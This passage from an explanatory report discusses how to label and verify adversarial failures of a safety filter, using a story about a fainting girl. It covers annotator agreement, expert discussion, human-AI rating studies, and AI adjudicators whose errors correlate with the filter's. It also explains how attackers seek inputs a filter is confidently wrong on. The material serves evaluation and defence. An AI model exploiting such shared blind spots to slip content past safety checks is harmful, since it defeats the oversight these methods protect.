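For a strict filter, a soft label may have the same effect as labelling the input unsafe. The injury project's final threshold was about 0.2%, so a filter that had learned to give Maria's story a 60%, or even 5%, probability of injury would block it. How much harm blocking does depends on the product. Ziegler and colleagues could reject a third of their generator's sentences with a negligible effect on quality, but a medical chatbot that refused every question about fainting would leave some users without an answer they need.

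Developers who discard contested inputs need a precise cut-off. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes collecting at least three expert judgements per item and excluding items with less than 60% agreement from the main score. If agreement means the share of experts who chose the more popular of two answers, this rule excludes no items judged by three or five experts, because a two-to-one split counts as 67% and a three-to-two split as 60%. If it means the share of pairs of experts who agree, the same splits count as 33% and 40%, and the rule excludes both.

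Revising the definition is worthwhile when the same question keeps coming up. If 40 of the 80 contested stories depend on whether fainting counts, one decision settles all 40. The developer then has to find and relabel the earlier stories about fainting, including those where the filter and the label agreed.

If the developer decides that losing consciousness counts as an injury, Maria's story is a confirmed failure and can go into either the training set or the test set. Any paraphrases should go into the same set, since a filter trained on one version may simply recognise the others.

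Each paraphrase also needs its own label, because rewording can remove the detail that showed an injury. Ziegler and colleagues made five to ten paraphrases of each handwritten example and kept only those the classifier accepted as harmless. Annotators saw an injury in 46% of the handwritten training examples but only 21% of the paraphrases. If each example produced about the same number of paraphrases, copying the original labels would have mislabelled at least a quarter of the paraphrases.

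### What discussion among experts adds

When annotators can't settle on a label for an input, a developer may ask experts to discuss it. Baig and colleagues tested whether discussion makes expert judgements more consistent. Each researcher scored 15 proposals in 90 minutes, spent 60 minutes discussing them with a partner, and then revised the scores. The table shows how often the resulting preferences matched those of two other researchers, who had scored the same proposals but had talked only with each other. Guessing would produce a match about 50% of the time.

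| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not help. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgements that researchers made after discussion and were highly confident in. Even then, the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance, because it compares only 76 preferences with 65. Comparing the results with the judgements of researchers outside the discussion was important because partners can persuade each other without moving closer to what other experts think.

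Selecting for strong confidence kept 65 of the 353 preferences, fewer than a fifth. That suits a benchmark builder who wants clear cases, but a developer with 500 apparent failures would lose most of them, probably including the hardest. Based on the schedule, the researchers spent about 90 hours producing a benchmark of 92 pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. Even so, a commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal and doubted this was enough to form a considered opinion.

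### Dividing cases between people and models

AI can label some inputs itself or help people label them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models was accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common answer, and people judged the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower.

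| Who judged the sentences | All 1,918 | The 280 low-confidence ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of human raters only | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people on the low-confidence ones | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, but people also saw evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% | about 85% |

The 85% is calculated from the other figures and assumes that the same 280 sentences went to people. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated, though a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. Raters benefited from search results and quoted evidence but relied too heavily on the AI when they also saw its verdict and confidence. The evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice.

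This division of labour works only if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong, but attackers look for inputs on which the model is confidently wrong. The filter gave Maria's story a 2% chance of containing an injury, so a rule based on the filter's confidence would not have sent it to a person. The rule would have to use a different model's confidence, and that model might make the same mistake.

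In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gained much less from combining people and models on harder material. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets, covering tasks such as recognising deception and unsafe plans, and required their screening models to score below 70%. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination with hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

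People were also worse at catching the model's mistakes when they had AI help. When they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues did not establish that the help caused this difference. Still, real failures in an adversarial set are by definition inputs that the attacked model got wrong, so letting that model suggest answers to annotators is risky even if it raises their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

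Offering raters alternatives did little to prevent this. On one dataset about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Together with the DeepMind results, this result suggests that annotators should see evidence but not the model's answer.

Other forms of help give annotators arguments. In a critique, a model points out flaws in an answer. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a human judge chooses between them. Jain and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed. A model called CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. Debate helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

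Debate therefore seems better suited to a long document, where a debater can quote the decisive line, than to Maria's story, which every annotator can read in full. Arguments can also mislead, as the invented quotations did in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues. Annotators should record an answer before they see any argument, since Jain and colleagues cite evidence that deciding first can reduce over-reliance on AI advice.

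### When the adjudicator is another model

A developer might also use a strong model to settle the disagreements outright. *TASTE* tests models on judgements that nobody can check against a known answer. The model has to choose which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none of them did clearly better than guessing.

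With 92 pairs, each of these scores has a margin of error of about ten points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and 41% may be the result of guessing with bad luck. The human figure is also rough, since it was 83% when Baig and colleagues counted only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

Part of the models' shortfall comes from their tendency to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions told them not to do. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score comes from the same test conditions, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. Asking an adjudicator again would not remove a consistent bias like this.

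The test may also understate what models can do. Fable 5 scored 48% when it used little reasoning, and the commenter who thought the researchers were rushed also noted that the model used few tokens and had no web search.

An AI adjudicator is most dangerous when it makes the same mistakes as the model under test. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, compared with 0.41 between those of a model and a human panel. Suppose an adjudicator repeats the filter's mistake on half of the 300 real failures and correctly rejects the 120 wrong labels. The filter's confirmed failure rate on the 10,000 inputs would then be 1.5% instead of 3%. If the developer trained on these verdicts, 150 injurious stories would enter the training set labelled as harmless.

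A shared blind spot leads the adjudicator to dismiss real failures rather than confirm false ones, so the developer can accept its verdict when it agrees with the attacker rather than the filter, and send every dismissal to human labellers. In the example, this would save five labels on each of 150 inputs without losing any real failures to the blind spot.

### What to report beside a robustness figure

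The developer could now report only that the filter failed on 5% of the inputs, but a reader would need several other figures to judge that result. Reports like this can affect important decisions. OpenAI, for example, uses evaluation results in deployment decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. It also warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

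| What to report | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Apparent failures | 500 of 10,000 (5.0%) |
| Confirmed failures | 300 (3.0%) |
| Confirmed and contested failures together | 380 (3.8%) |
| Label errors among the apparent failures | 120 of 500 (24%) |
| Estimated failures hidden by wrong labels | 95 (interval 11 to 340) |
| Agreement before adjudication | 84% on the apparent failures, about 90% on the random sample |

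The developer should report kappa and the category counts alongside the agreement figures. The developer should also give an interval for the 24%, based on known-answer controls from the selected inputs, because the annotators who rechecked the labels make mistakes too.

Results on the verified inputs matter most when the developer tests a new filter. Suppose the new filter correctly classifies 290 of the 300 confirmed failures and all 120 inputs whose original labels were wrong. It would score 69% (290 of 420) against the original labels, but 97% on the confirmed failures alone. The confirmed failures can't provide a fair comparison with the old filter, because they include only inputs that it got wrong.

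Guo makes three similar requests for image benchmarks. Builders should run their failure screen on a set that people have relabelled and report the error rate among the images it keeps. Developers should report a model's accuracy on corrected labels alongside the original figure, and maintainers should publish corrected answer sets, which may accept several labels for one image. For a safety filter, the developer could also publish the individual votes and the version of the definition behind each label, so that others could apply their own rule to the 80 contested inputs.
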